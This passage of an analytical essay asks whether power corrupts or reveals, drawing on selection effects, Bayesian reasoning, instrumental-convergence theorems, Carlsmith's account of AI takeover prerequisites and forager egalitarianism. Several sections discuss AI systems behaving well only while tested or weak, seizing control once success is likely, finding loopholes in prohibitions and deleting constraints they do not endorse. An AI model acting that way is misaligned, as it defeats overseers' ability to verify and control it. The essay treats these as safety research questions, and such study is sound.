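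The evidence for the evolutionary account is thin. Yudkowsky himself noted that forager bands seem to have kept any one man from rising far above the others, which is awkward for the account. One reader pointed out that Hitler and Stalin used nearly unlimited power to get more of it and to hurt supposed enemies, and showed little interest in the comforts the theory predicts they would seek. Another suspected that Stalin would have approved of sending opponents to the camps even before he had the power to do it.

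After a reporter wrote a hostile piece about him, Yudkowsky drafted a story about the experience, and it occurred to him that he could make the reporter look bad and nobody would correct him. The thought gave him a rush of pleasure that took several minutes to fade. This is one man's introspection, and a wish for revenge would explain the pleasure about as well as the prospect of power would. But if power does trigger a motive in this way, an honest person might get some warning of it by vividly imagining having power.

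### Who gets power in the first place

Comparing rulers with other people doesn't show what power did to the rulers, because they may behave worse on average only because worse people become rulers. *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review, says that much of the fieldwork on power can't rule this out. Laboratory studies avoid the problem by assigning power at random, but according to the review, participants in many of them could have guessed what the experimenters expected and acted accordingly.

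Ajeya Cotra, in *Does power corrupt?*, suspects that "the corrupt gain power" is a more reliable pattern than "power corrupts". Her example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who she thinks was a ruthless gambler before he had billions, was the same while he had them, and probably still is. She points out that the two patterns lead to nearly opposite advice: if power corrupts, good people should avoid it, but if bad people merely seek it more, good people should seek it too.

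A reader replied that good people can't be sure which group they are in. If 10% of ambitious people would misuse power, and they are four times as likely as the rest to get it, then about 31% of those who end up in power will misuse it, though power hasn't changed any of them. If they are nine times as likely, the figure is 50%. An ambitious person who thinks there is a 10% chance that she would misuse power should therefore raise that estimate considerably on learning that she has gained it.

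*Cheating at the Top* provides some evidence that a dominant personality, which helps people gain power, explains dishonesty more consistently than power itself does.

### What an observer can check

Following one person over time removes the selection problem, and a few observable facts can then help separate the explanations. The table shows roughly what to expect under each. "Unchanged goals" here means that the agent had no harmful aim to hide.

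| Explanation | After the agent loses power | Where conduct changes | Preparation beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting corruption | Some of the change remains | Possibly everywhere | None for the later abuses |
| Motive that power switches on | The change fades | Possibly everywhere | None for the later abuses |
| Revelation | Old restraint returns if hiding still pays | Where constraints relaxed | Likely, if the agent saw the chance coming |
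| Unchanged goals | Old conduct returns with the old options and risks | Where options or risks changed | Possible, if the agent saw the new options coming |

If someone's conduct reverts when they lose power, that counts against a lasting change of goals, but not against a motive that power switches on, since losing power could switch it off again. Reversion also fits revelation and unchanged goals. It doesn't rule out lasting corruption, though, because a man who learned in office to love humiliating people may stop afterwards only because he no longer has subordinates to humiliate. How he treats waiters or his family would be more informative, because he has about as much power over them as he did before he took office.

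A change in conduct that persists after someone loses power is harder to explain with fixed goals. If his old options and risks have returned but his old conduct hasn't, something in him has changed, though it may be his beliefs or habits rather than his final goals. His situation is also rarely the same as before, because a former ruler has enemies, money and a reputation that he didn't have while rising to power.

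The best-known claim about reversion in politicians concerns "hubris syndrome", David Owen's term for leaders becoming grandiose, reckless and contemptuous of advice after some time in power. Owen, a neurologist and former British foreign secretary, says in The Conversation's *Hubris, power and the correct way to topple dictators* that people who worked with Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair noticed a change after several years, and that Thatcher "was not always hubristic". The Independent reports that the syndrome tends to clear up when leaders leave office. But *Power and Autistic Traits* describes this only as an assumption. Selten (2023) writes in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems* that he knows of no systematic study of what happens afterwards, though anecdotes suggest to him that the lack of self-criticism often persists.

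Selten also thinks most of these leaders probably functioned very well before they had power, since it's hard to win elections while showing exaggerated pride and contempt for others. But a proud and contemptuous candidate who wanted to win would hide those traits, as Caro believed climbers do, so the argument supports revelation at least as well as change. Selten's proposal to follow successful young politicians for years would be more useful, particularly if the researchers also interviewed people the politicians had no reason to impress.

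Over shorter periods, there is better evidence that conduct varies with power, or at least with the feeling of it. The World Economic Forum's *Why abusive bosses might actually feel bad about the way they act* (2017) describes a three-week survey of 116 leaders, who were more likely to be abusive when they felt powerful. Those who had been abusive had trouble relaxing after work. Foulk, one of the researchers, adds that agreeable people seemed better able to resist the effect. A permanent change of goals can't explain behavior that comes and goes within three weeks. But a boss who feels powerful may have a stronger motive that day, or may just think she can get away with more, and the surveys don't separate the two.

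It also helps to look at where conduct changed. Suppose the public health official who started fining people for refusing a vaccine also becomes rude to her sister, who lives in another town and is already vaccinated. Unchanged goals can't easily explain the rudeness, because her new authority didn't change her options or risks with her sister. Similarly, in the token game, influence over a university decision changed how much people gave without affecting what a token was worth or what a partner could do, so neither new options nor new risks can account for the change. Guinote and colleagues think power made people's habitual ideas come to mind more readily, which would be a change in psychology without any change in final goals.

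If conduct changes only where constraints did, a general change of character is less likely. This can be checked at a single point in time for some rulers, such as Leopold II, who had limited power in Belgium and nearly unlimited power in the Congo. But the check can't separate revelation from unchanged goals, because a hidden aim and an innocent one could both produce harsher conduct where harshness had become safe.

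Evidence of preparation can help rule out corruption, provided the person was preparing for the later abuse and not just for winning office. Lyndon Johnson's careful flattery of his patrons, for example, shows only that he wanted to rise. But if a police chief draws up a list of journalists to arrest years before he controls the courts, power didn't create his intention, because he had it first. It would still take more evidence to learn whether he wanted the arrests for their own sake or as a means to something else.

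If an observer finds no evidence of preparation, the person may still have had the aim. Some people don't prepare because they never expect to gain power, and others are too careful to write anything down.

### How little good conduct proves

Voters and employers need to know how a candidate will use power before they hand it over, but they can only see how the candidate behaves without it. King Lear has the same problem when he divides his kingdom according to how well his daughters flatter him.

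Suppose that 20% of the agents in some group would turn on their partners once they were strong enough, and that the rest are steady and never would. While weak, a steady agent behaves well 98% of the time. One that would turn behaves well 97% of the time, because as long as its chance of success is below the takeover threshold it has nearly the same reasons to cooperate. After *n* good observations and no bad ones, the probability that an agent would turn is

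0.2 × 0.97ⁿ / (0.2 × 0.97ⁿ + 0.8 × 0.98ⁿ)

by Bayes' rule, which divides the probability of seeing this record from an agent that would turn by the probability of seeing it from any agent. For *n* = 20, the result is 0.109 / (0.109 + 0.534), or about 17%. Twenty good observations have lowered the estimate by only three percentage points. It would take more than 300 to get it down to 1%.

Good conduct is such weak evidence because both kinds of agent behave well almost equally often. A lapse is only slightly more informative. Lapses occur 3% of the time in agents that would turn and 2% of the time in steady ones, so a single lapse at the start would raise the estimate from 20% to 27%, and it would take about 40 good observations to cancel that out. The calculation assumes that the observations are independent. Twenty polite meetings with the same boss in the room probably provide much less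 evidence than twenty separate observations.

One observation of the agent when it is strong would be far more informative. If steady agents still behave well 98% of the time and the others only 10%, then seeing the strong agent behave well once lowers the estimated chance that it is not steady from 20% to about 2.5%. It would take more than 200 observations of good behavior by a weak agent to have the same effect. An observer who wants to know how an agent will act with power therefore learns most from seeing it with power. This part of the idea that power reveals is sound, and accepting it doesn't require deciding whether the agent's conduct when weak or when strong is more real.

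People often try to get such evidence safely by granting power in small steps, such as by having a new treasurer manage a small fund before a large one. This works well against a thief who would steal from either fund, but badly against someone waiting for the large one, because stealing from the small fund would ruin his chances.

If agents that would turn can tell exactly when they are being tested, and behave as well as the steady ones during tests, then good conduct in tests doesn't change the estimated chance that an agent will turn. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues similarly that when an AI model can recognize an evaluation, its behavior alone can't establish its underlying alignment, however thorough the testing.

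### The omnipotence test

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky suggests that designers ask what would happen if their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the result would be terrible, they have built something that would hurt them if it could, and only its ignorance and weakness are protecting them. He thinks they should treat that as a bug even if they are confident that the AI will never have such power.

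He compares it to a rocket whose engines would explode if four planets lined up. Even if the next alignment were a century away, NASA engineers who found this out would conclude that something was wrong with the program in general, and that the planets had merely revealed it.

The test sets the chance of success in the takeover threshold to 1. The value of failure then no longer matters, and the agent seizes control if it prefers that to cooperating. The test can be applied without knowing whether power would corrupt the AI, whether it had a hidden aim or whether it was pursuing the same innocent goal throughout, because the AI fails in all three cases if it would cause a catastrophe.

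An AI can pass without using unlimited power wisely if it fails safely, for example by noticing that something strange has happened and shutting itself down until a human has looked into it. Yudkowsky would rather have an AI that pauses itself whenever it gains an ability nobody has approved than one that relies on programmers to notice and press a button in time. He also wants outside precautions, such as keeping the hardware in a cage that blocks radio signals, as a second line of defense in case the designers were wrong about the first.

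In the comments on Arbital's version of *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, one reader doubted that the standard was worth meeting in full. In a world with many AI systems, it would require staying safe even if one system became all-knowing while the others did not advance, and he didn't expect such large gaps to develop unnoticed. Someone replied that a good design should detect the gap and stop. Another participant said the two were partly talking past each other, because the reader had only claimed that the scenario was unlikely, not that it was safe.

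Nobody can run the test in practice, either. Developers can't give a system unlimited power, and if they try to convince it that it has such power, it may detect the deception. Yudkowsky imagines designers who can work out from the code what an AI would do. But a neural network's goals come from training, and its developers can't easily tell what they are, so "Why not write different code?" is a harder question for them than it sounds.

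Another objection is that most people we trust might fail. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* argues that neither ordinary people nor powerful ones could safely decide the far future, because most people have no coherent wishes about it and would choose something bad if they had to decide on the spot, and the people who reach the top are often worse. Some participants in online discussions instead expect that a random decent person with unlimited power would gradually become kinder. Nobody has ever had unlimited power, so neither side has much evidence.

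If the pessimists are right, failing the test doesn't show that an agent is unusually wicked. Your accountant might do dreadful things as ruler of the universe and still be a good accountant, because you rely on her conduct within limits that will probably hold. One could say the same of an AI with modest abilities and dependable outside controls. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that designers can't count on those limits for a very advanced AI, and that they choose what they build, whereas nobody designed the accountant.

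The objection is also weaker if a safe failure counts as a pass. An accountant who woke up omnipotent could pass without a plan for the universe, by leaving everything alone until other people had been able to discuss it with her. Many people might manage that for an afternoon. It would be harder for someone who cared intensely about ending a famine or a war, because people she could save would die every hour she waited.

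## Which goals make conduct depend on power

How much an agent's conduct changes with power depends partly on its goals. However, the best-known theory on the subject, instrumental convergence, is about what agents with very different goals have in common. According to this theory, some instrumental goals serve a wide range of final goals. Tarsney credits the idea mainly to Stephen Omohundro, who wrote about it in 2008, and to Bostrom's 2012 paper. Bostrom lists surviving, keeping one's final goals intact, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. An AI that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to make paperclips would both fail if somebody switched them off, and both would do better with more computers.

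Agents with different goals may behave alike while they are gathering power, then differently once they start using it. Suppose one young politician wants to build railways and another wants to enrich his cousins. Both need votes, donors and a seat on a good committee, so for years they may behave almost identically. Once they control budgets, one builds railways and the other creates unnecessary jobs for his family, though neither has changed his goals.

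### What Turner and colleagues proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of instrumental convergence for a simple kind of world, in which an agent's actions move it between a finite number of states. A reward function, which represents the agent's goal, gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible. The paper measures an agent's power in a state by how well it could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. An agent that has been switched off has little power because it can't move to any other state.

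*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the main idea with a simplified version of Pac-Man. Pac-Man can let a ghost kill him, or he can escape and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 to him, in some order. Death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders and a piece of fruit is the best in the other four, so most orders favor escaping.

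In the theorem, "most" refers to a count over all the ways of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. For any reward function, if one action leaves more options open than another, at least as many shuffles favor the first action as favor the second.

The proof requires that the agent act optimally in a finite world it can fully observe. The larger set of options must also contain a copy of the smaller one, with the same structure but different states. To show that agents tend to avoid being shut down, Turner and colleagues also assume that the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. If rewards are drawn in the same way for every state, an agent that cares only about the next step has no tendency to keep its options open.

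Turner and Tadepalli later showed that the agent needn't act optimally, as long as changing its goal can redirect its choices in the right way. An agent that walks into the ghost regardless of its goal doesn't meet this condition.

These theorems keep the world fixed and vary the goal, whereas an agent gaining power keeps its goal while its world changes. The same counting is still useful for such an agent. Suppose it can reach two outcomes as a loyal subordinate and one more by breaking free, and it values all three differently. The new outcome is its favorite in a third of the shuffles of its values. If it later becomes strong enough to reach eight new outcomes by breaking free, one of those is its favorite in 80% of the shuffles. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a related result: the more power is at stake, the larger the share of possible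 goals that favor seeking it. But that share doesn't show how much any one agent would risk to get power.

Turner and colleagues also describe a world in which seeking power is a detour for most goals, and they say they don't yet understand when power-seeking agents will tend to disempower others. They acknowledge that designers try to choose good goals for their AI systems rather than picking them at random, but think this may be hard to do well.

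### Options that can't be ranked by power

In Tarsney's more general model, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, each a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. In the simplest case, a promotion gives someone more power by letting her do everything she could do before and something more. Someone whose goals are unknown is more likely than not to accept it, since she can't lose by it and may gain. If the promotion extends what she can do in every direction, as a large sum of money might, anyone with any preferences will accept it and will run at least a small risk to get it.

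Most real promotions bring power but also take something away, such as free evenings. Tarsney therefore asks whether power can be measured so that, for any two options, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the one with more power. He proves that no such measure exists for power or for any other convergent goal.

A small version of his proof involves a diplomat whose ministry assigns postings by drawing a slip from a hat with one slip for each of four cities. She may either remove one slip or add two more for one city. If she removes one, each remaining city has a 1/3 chance. If she adds two, her chosen city has a 1/2 chance and each of the others has a 1/6 chance.

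If she would be happy anywhere but one city, she should remove that city's slip, which makes her certain to be happy. Adding slips would leave a 1/6 chance of the city she dreads. If she would be happy in only one city, she should add slips for it, because that gives her a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Tarsney calls these two kinds of agent "easy to please" and "hard to please". Nobody can say which offer she will probably take without knowing which kind she is, or at least which kind is more common. So no fact about which offer gives more power would help to predict her choice.

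If the ministry lets her pick the city herself, she can't do better, whatever her tastes. Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents that could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nobody has quite that much, but near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. He thinks instrumental convergence may predict rather little in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have rivals and must give up a quiet private life.

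Even near-absolute power is worth more to some agents than to others. The diplomat who wants only one city would accept almost a 50% risk of a city she dislikes in exchange for the right to choose, because choosing would raise her chance of happiness from 1/2 to 1. The one who dreads only one city has no reason to take any risk for that right, because she can already be certain of a posting she likes.

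An agent can also want power without wanting power over others. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza who all like the same toppings and are so meek that they would accept anyone's suggestion. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Once they want different toppings and stop accepting every suggestion, one person can get more control only if the others have less.

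### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that people often infer that agents will pursue power merely because it would help them. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. *The Veto Variable* (2026) builds on instrumental convergence but concedes a similar point: "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction".

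Arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe need the still stronger claim that many agents will pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. Most people pursue some money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people wouldn't enjoy ruling it.

He doesn't think the theorems about optimal policies fill the gap. Suppose designers replace an AI's single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the AI can never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor going there. If a real AI would do the same, designers have an easy way to make it harmless. If instead a clever AI would notice that Dreamland's states are much the same and treat them as one, then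 counting states is a poor guide to what it will do. It seems to me that any sensible agent would treat them as one, since a choice among nearly identical states gives it little freedom.

Thorstad also doubts that shuffling an agent's values reveals much about the agent. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If he could also blackmail or murder her, a random shuffle of his values over the four outcomes would favor a crime three times out of four. But the extra options don't make him any more likely to have a criminal's values. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes a similar point using the researcher Ben Garfinkel's comparison with cars. Most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, but that is no reason to expect a particular car to break down. Whether it works depends on how well its makers could select the arrangement they wanted,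 and it is still an open question how well AI developers can do the same.

These objections are strong against arguments that treat a real agent's goals as a random draw, but weaker against the fixed-goal explanation, which starts from the agent's actual goals.

### Whether scruples have a price

One weakness of the bank robbery example is that an agent's scruples may have been tested only where breaking them would have left it worse off. A philosopher who robbed a bank would probably go to prison, and even if he escaped, he might lose his career and friends. One would therefore expect him not to rob banks, whether he would never do it under any circumstances or would do it for enough money at good enough odds. Thorstad could reply that he knows what he would do, but Yudkowsky's sincere revolutionary also thought he knew this about himself before he had power.

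The same problem affects one of Thorstad's arguments about AI. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone alive with tumors to speed up its research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer shows that it understood what was wrong with the plan, and older arguments about AI sometimes gave too little weight to the possibility of such understanding. But the model was answering a question in a chat, and would have gained nothing by saying yes.

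An agent can have a sincere scruple against seizing control and still do it if the gain is large enough. In the worked example, cooperation was worth 5 to the agent, successful seizure of control 12, and failure −10. Suppose that violating the scruple lowers the agent's payoff by 8 whether or not it succeeds. Success is then worth only 4 and failure −18, so the agent cooperates even if it is certain to win. If it later becomes able to do more with control, so that success would be worth 24 before subtracting the 8, its takeover threshold is (5 + 18)/(16 + 18), or about 0.68. Someone who had watched it pass up a certain victory would have correctly concluded that it had principles. It still has the same principles, but the gain from control can now outweigh them.

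Not every scruple gives way once the stakes are high enough. Someone who refuses to rob a bank out of concern for the people in it has more reason to refuse to conquer a country, because conquest would hurt more people. If the harm grows as fast as the gain, extra power needn't make her more tempted. A scruple whose weight stays fixed as the stakes rise, such as discomfort about breaking a rule, is easier to outweigh. Thorstad's own reasons include the welfare of others, so he might keep refusing at higher stakes than the worked example suggests.

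The reply therefore weakens Thorstad's evidence but doesn't refute his conclusion, because an agent's good conduct when crime wouldn't benefit it isn't evidence that it would behave badly if crime did.

### What an agent needs before it will seize power

In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out three kinds of prerequisite for an AI to seek power in a way its makers didn't intend. These prerequisites also apply reasonably well to people.

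The first requirement is agency. The AI has to make plans and stick to them long enough to carry them out. It also has to consider a plan that involves seizing power.

The AI must also care about what happens in the world, and over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. An AI that has ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help.

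Finally, the agent needs an incentive, so its best plan for seizing power must look better to it than its best alternative. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million, with about a 50% chance of success. She will have to leave the country and live under a false name if she succeeds, and may go to prison if she fails. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants $10 million on those terms, how strongly she objects to lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

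In the threshold formula, *C* is her present life, *T* is the money and the life on the run minus her dislike of what she would have to do, and *F* includes prison.

Rising power mostly affects the incentive to take over. If an agent can take over easily and in many ways, it hardly needs to consider failure, and it can probably find a way that its scruples allow. Even a slight preference for being in control is then enough reason to take over. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments about AI takeover rely heavily on this extreme case, and that it is much less clear whether an AI that might fail would try.

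Even an agent that is sure to win has a reason to seize power only if it wants what it would end up with. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives the example of someone who would happily accept a peaceful, flourishing kingdom. If he could take the kingdom only by destroying it with nuclear weapons, he would end up with a wasteland instead.

### How conduct varies with different goals

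The threshold formula shows how much the goal matters. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of what it wants by cooperating and none if it tries to seize control and fails. A successful seizure could get it 20 units when it is fairly weak, and 1,000 when it is stronger and can make better use of control. The table shows how likely success must be before each kind of agent would try.

| What the agent wants | Success brings 20 units | Success brings 1,000 units |
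|---|---|---|
| As many units as possible, with no deadline | Above 50% | Above 1% |
| 12 units and no more | Above 83% | Above 83% |
| As many as possible by Friday, when a seizure takes a month | Never tries | Never tries |
| As many as possible, with a scruple that costs 15 units to break | Never tries | Above 2.5% |
| As many as possible, with a side constraint against seizing control | Never tries | Never tries |

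An agent's conduct depends most on its power when its goal is open-ended and long-term. More control always brings such an agent more of what it wants, so its threshold keeps falling as the possible gain grows. Greed is open-ended, but so is the goal of saving as many lives as possible. The health official's goal had a limit, because she could not vaccinate more than everyone in her town. If she had wanted to prevent as many deaths as possible anywhere, she could have used far more power than the council gave her.

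A satiable goal is one that an agent can fully achieve, after which more resources are of no use. An agent with such a goal has little reason to gamble if cooperation already gives it nearly enough, but it has more reason if cooperation leaves it far short. If the agent in the table got only 3 units by cooperating, it would gamble whenever its chance of success was above 25%.

Satiable goals can still lead an agent to seize power if doing so is easy enough. Bostrom imagined an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip. It takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists, and make spares in case it doesn't. Suppose the AI is 99% sure that it has succeeded, and control of the world would make it completely sure. If a failed takeover would make the AI certain to fail at its task, it should attempt one only if the chance of success is above 99%. Bostrom's example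 therefore works only because the takeover carries almost no risk.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* describes a person who wants to make one paperclip and also to spend the next week with her family. Taking over the world would make her slightly surer of getting the paperclip, but if it required a month of hacking and building, she would do better to stay at home. An agent with a satiable goal may therefore behave the same way across a wide range of power and change only when taking control requires almost no time or effort.

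How long an agent wants its goal to stay achieved affects how much its conduct depends on its power. A king who wants only to keep his throne has a modest goal in one sense, but he may want to keep it for life and leave it to his son. Every capable rival is then a possible threat, and greater power gives him more ways to deal with rivals.

Agents with short-term goals often have no use for power because they couldn't get it in time. Someone who has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a plan to take over the world that needs months. But agents that already have power can often act faster. A president can do in an afternoon what would take a clerk ten years, so a plan the clerk has no time for may still be open to the president. Carlsmith thinks many useful AI tasks are too short to reward large grabs for power. Others, such as growing a company over five years or managing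 a retirement portfolio, take longer. He sees no strong commercial reason to build AI that cares about the entire future.

A side constraint is a limit on the means an agent will use, whatever the gain. In principle it makes conduct depend much less on power, because a bigger prize can't outweigh it. While the prize is small, though, an observer can't easily distinguish a side constraint from a scruple that a large enough prize would outweigh. In the table, both agents refuse to try for 20 units, and they act differently only when the prize is larger.

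Growing power also gives an agent more ways around a constraint. An official who refuses to lie may later gain control over which statistics her department publishes, and she could then mislead the public without saying anything false. AI researchers call the general problem "nearest unblocked neighbor". If designers forbid one harmful plan, a clever AI may find a similar plan that the prohibition doesn't cover.

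Carlsmith suspects this problem may be manageable if designers have good control over an AI's constraints. They could forbid lying, manipulating people, hacking, and anything else they wouldn't approve of at the time. Together, these bans would block most routes to a takeover. But designers can't forbid every kind of power-seeking if they want a useful system, because an AI that runs a company, for example, has to win customers and raise money.

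It also matters whether the agent agrees with its constraints. A man with a phobia he thinks irrational might get rid of it if he could, while a man who values honesty has no wish to become a liar. An AI that gained the ability to modify itself might likewise remove constraints it regarded as a nuisance and keep the ones it endorsed. A constraint it didn't endorse could therefore work perfectly until the AI became powerful enough to delete it.

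A few goals don't fit this scheme. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible, and a weaker AI that destroys itself to make room for a stronger one with the same goals. Carlsmith considers an AI that comes to value power for its own sake because training rewarded it for gaining power. If holding power had caused the AI to value it this way, the change would count as corruption.

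### Shaping motives and shaping options

People who deal with an agent that is gaining power can try to shape what it wants or what it can do. Carlsmith calls these motivation control and option control. Societies use both against crime by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by making theft difficult and risky. In the table above, better motives would move an agent to a different row, while control over its options could keep it from reaching the column on the right.

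Control over an agent's motives doesn't have to be perfect if the limits on its power are good enough, and vice versa. A bank can employ people who would steal a billion dollars as long as no employee can move that much alone. Carlsmith thinks debates about AI have focused too much on the extremes of building an AI that would be safe with any amount of power and containing one assumed to have the worst possible motives. He expects a mixture of the two approaches to remain useful for advanced AI.

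Option control usually gets harder as an agent grows stronger, because the agent can resist the people who impose it. Controlling a highly capable AI may require other highly capable AIs. Carlsmith worries that those AIs might help it, or might separately stop following human instructions.

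## How egalitarian forager bands restrain would-be dominants

Some small societies keep anyone from becoming powerful, so they don't have to control a powerful person. Nomadic foragers are the best-known example. They live by hunting and gathering, move camp several times a year and usually form bands of a few dozen people. A band may have a headman, but he can only advise, and if he starts giving orders the others will probably ignore him or laugh at him.

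Christopher Boehm, an American anthropologist who also studied wild chimpanzees, argued that forager bands contain would-be dominants, members inclined to control the others, and that equality lasts because the rest join forces to hold them down. He didn't think foragers were born with less desire to dominate than anyone else. He argued this in a 1993 article, parts of which appear in P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*. Boehm (1999), in *Hierarchy in the Forest*, describes the result as a pyramid of power turned upside down. He calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy, a group in which the rank and file jointly dominate anyone who tries to lead by force.

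Boehm was partly answering a puzzle raised by another anthropologist, Bruce Knauft. The African great apes live in hierarchies, and so have most human societies since chiefdoms began to spread about 5,000 years ago. Nomadic foragers don't, and Knauft thought humans had lived much as they do for a very long time before chiefdoms. It would be odd for a species to lose its taste for hierarchy for so long and then suddenly regain it. Boehm replied that humans never lost it. People with the same inclinations end up under a despot if a strong man can get his way, and in an egalitarian band if everyone else unites against him.

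### Where the evidence comes from

In 1981 and 1982 Boehm worked through a Harvard library's ethnographies, anthropologists' accounts of how particular peoples live. He looked for groups that had resisted or punished someone who tried to control them, and for small societies that an individual had managed to rule. The 1993 article covered 48 societies, including settled tribes as well as foragers. He sorted the sanctions by severity, from criticism to execution, and set aside killings of supposed witches because the killers may not have been consciously objecting to domination.

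Boehm's sample wasn't random. He favored the more detailed ethnographies, covered perhaps half of those available in English or French, and searched scores of them to find a few dozen usable reports. He found clear cases of groups restraining upstarts in Africa, Asia, Australia and both Americas, but nobody can tell from such a sample how often the sanctions succeed. He found execution on only three continents and desertion on two, so his belief that nomadic foragers everywhere use much the same sanctions is partly a guess.

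Some of the gaps in the record are easy to explain. An anthropologist who stays for a year or two will probably miss a crisis that happens once in a generation, and colonial governments discouraged people from executing bullies. A band in which nobody tried to dominate the others is harder to interpret. Potential upstarts may have held back because they expected to be punished, as Boehm tends to assume, or there may have been nobody who wanted to dominate.

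### From insults to execution

The best-described case comes from the Ju/'hoansi, foragers of the Kalahari Desert whom older books call the !Kung. Boehm takes it from the anthropologist Richard Lee, who learned that a man who has killed a large animal mustn't announce it. He sits down quietly, and when someone asks what he saw, he says he is no good at hunting and saw nothing, or maybe just a tiny animal. The others then know he has killed something big. When they go to carry the meat home, they complain loudly that he has dragged them out for a pile of bones.

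A healer explained to Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief and of everyone else as his servants. The insults "cool his heart and make him gentle." The healer also expected a boaster's pride to lead him to kill somebody one day, so the Ju/'hoansi put him down early, when all it takes is a few rude remarks. (A declining country that attacks a rising one because of the commitment problem has a similar motive but a much more expensive remedy.)

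The Ju/'hoansi also have a rule that the meat belongs to the owner of the first arrow to hit the animal, who must share it out. Men often trade arrows, so the owner may not have been on the hunt, and the best hunter doesn't always get to distribute the meat he killed.

Many sanctions elsewhere are similarly mild. The Pintupi of Australia openly criticized the leader of one small community when they came to feel that he thought himself better than the rest and was making decisions alone. The Paliyan of India mocked men who invoked the gods while trying to take charge in a crisis, and mocked the gods as well. When a would-be chief among the Hadza of Tanzania tried to persuade others to work for him, they let him see that they found it funny.

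People can also just disobey. Jean Briggs, an anthropologist who lived with the Utku, a small Inuit band in northern Canada, in the 1960s, saw her adoptive father, Inuttiaq, lose authority this way. He led the band's church services and began telling people when to stand. They obeyed at first, then more and more of them ignored him, and he gave up. Standing in church is a small demand, but Boehm thinks people worried about where such boldness might lead.

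Followers can leave a leader they object to. The Batek of Malaysia moved away from men who were too belligerent, and Apaches joined other bands if their chief was a liar. A group may instead send the offender away. The Aranda of Australia did this for several weeks to an older man who tried to usurp other people's ritual rights. A group may also remove a leader from his position but let him stay. The Assiniboin of North America, for example, could overthrow a chief for stinginess. Leaders can also be removed for reasons other than domination. Some Alaskan hunters of large sea mammals replaced their boat's leader if he went a whole season without a kill.

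Killing is the last resort, and it is dangerous because the target may kill first and his relatives may want revenge. Bands often avoid revenge by having one of the man's own relatives kill him, and Inuit bands seem to have got rid of repeat murderers this way. Among the Hadza, the killer runs little risk, since every man has weapons for large game and can ambush an enemy or kill him in his sleep. But when some Ju/'hoansi killed a much-feared murderer in broad daylight, they did it so clumsily that there were other casualties.

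### Why a would-be dominant acts modestly

A man who wants to control his band is unlikely to succeed if everyone else unites against him, and he could be killed if he fails. Even exile might be fatal, since hardly anyone can survive alone in the Arctic. His chance of success is therefore far below his takeover threshold. But a skilled hunter who shares his meat and never gives orders can earn respect, and the band may take his advice about where to camp. So even if he cares only about getting his way, he does best to be generous and play down his achievements.

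A man who is modest by nature will act the same way, so it helps to look at how someone treats those who can't unite against him. Inuttiaq beat his dogs with unusual fury and had fantasies "full of stabbings, whippings, and murders." Briggs had the impression that Inuttiaq's wife ran more quickly than other wives to do his bidding. Yet he never lost his temper with people. Boehm also mentions the Arapaho, mounted hunters in North America, who expected their chiefs to be strong in dealing with whites and humble at home, and the chiefs hated having to be humble.

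These men seem to have still wanted to dominate but controlled how they acted on that desire. A few such cases can't show that most foragers want to dominate.

In Boehm's thesis, people's goals stay constant, which fits both revelation and the fixed-goal explanation. A man who holds back may enjoy domination for its own sake (revelation), or he may want only meat, wives and respect, and bully people once that becomes the easiest way to get them (the fixed-goal explanation).

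Boehm believed that people are born with a disposition to dominate, which suggests that power reveals this disposition rather than creating it. Robert Kelly, an anthropologist who specializes in foragers, thinks that people are born to compete but not to dominate. Boehm called this untenable, because when social animals compete face to face, natural selection keeps the tendencies to threaten, attack and submit. He may be right, but we still wouldn't know whether a particular bully loves bullying or only what he gets by it.

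The rest of the band has a problem too, because somebody has to confront the bully first. Suppose he would kill one person before the others overpowered him. A man who confronts him alone will die, while each of nine men who confront him together has a one in nine chance of dying. Each would be safer if the other eight did it without him. Gossip probably helps, because people can find out in private who else has had enough before anyone confronts him.

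### When would-be dominants get their way

Sometimes the rest of the band is too frightened to act. Early Scandinavian explorers in Greenland described a physically powerful shaman, credited with supernatural powers, who had killed more than once. His band took no action against him and treated him with great respect. Boehm knew of no nomadic band in which such a man had ruled for life or passed his power to a successor, and he guessed that somebody eventually dealt with this one too. His thesis predicts this, but the explorers' reports end too early for anyone to check.

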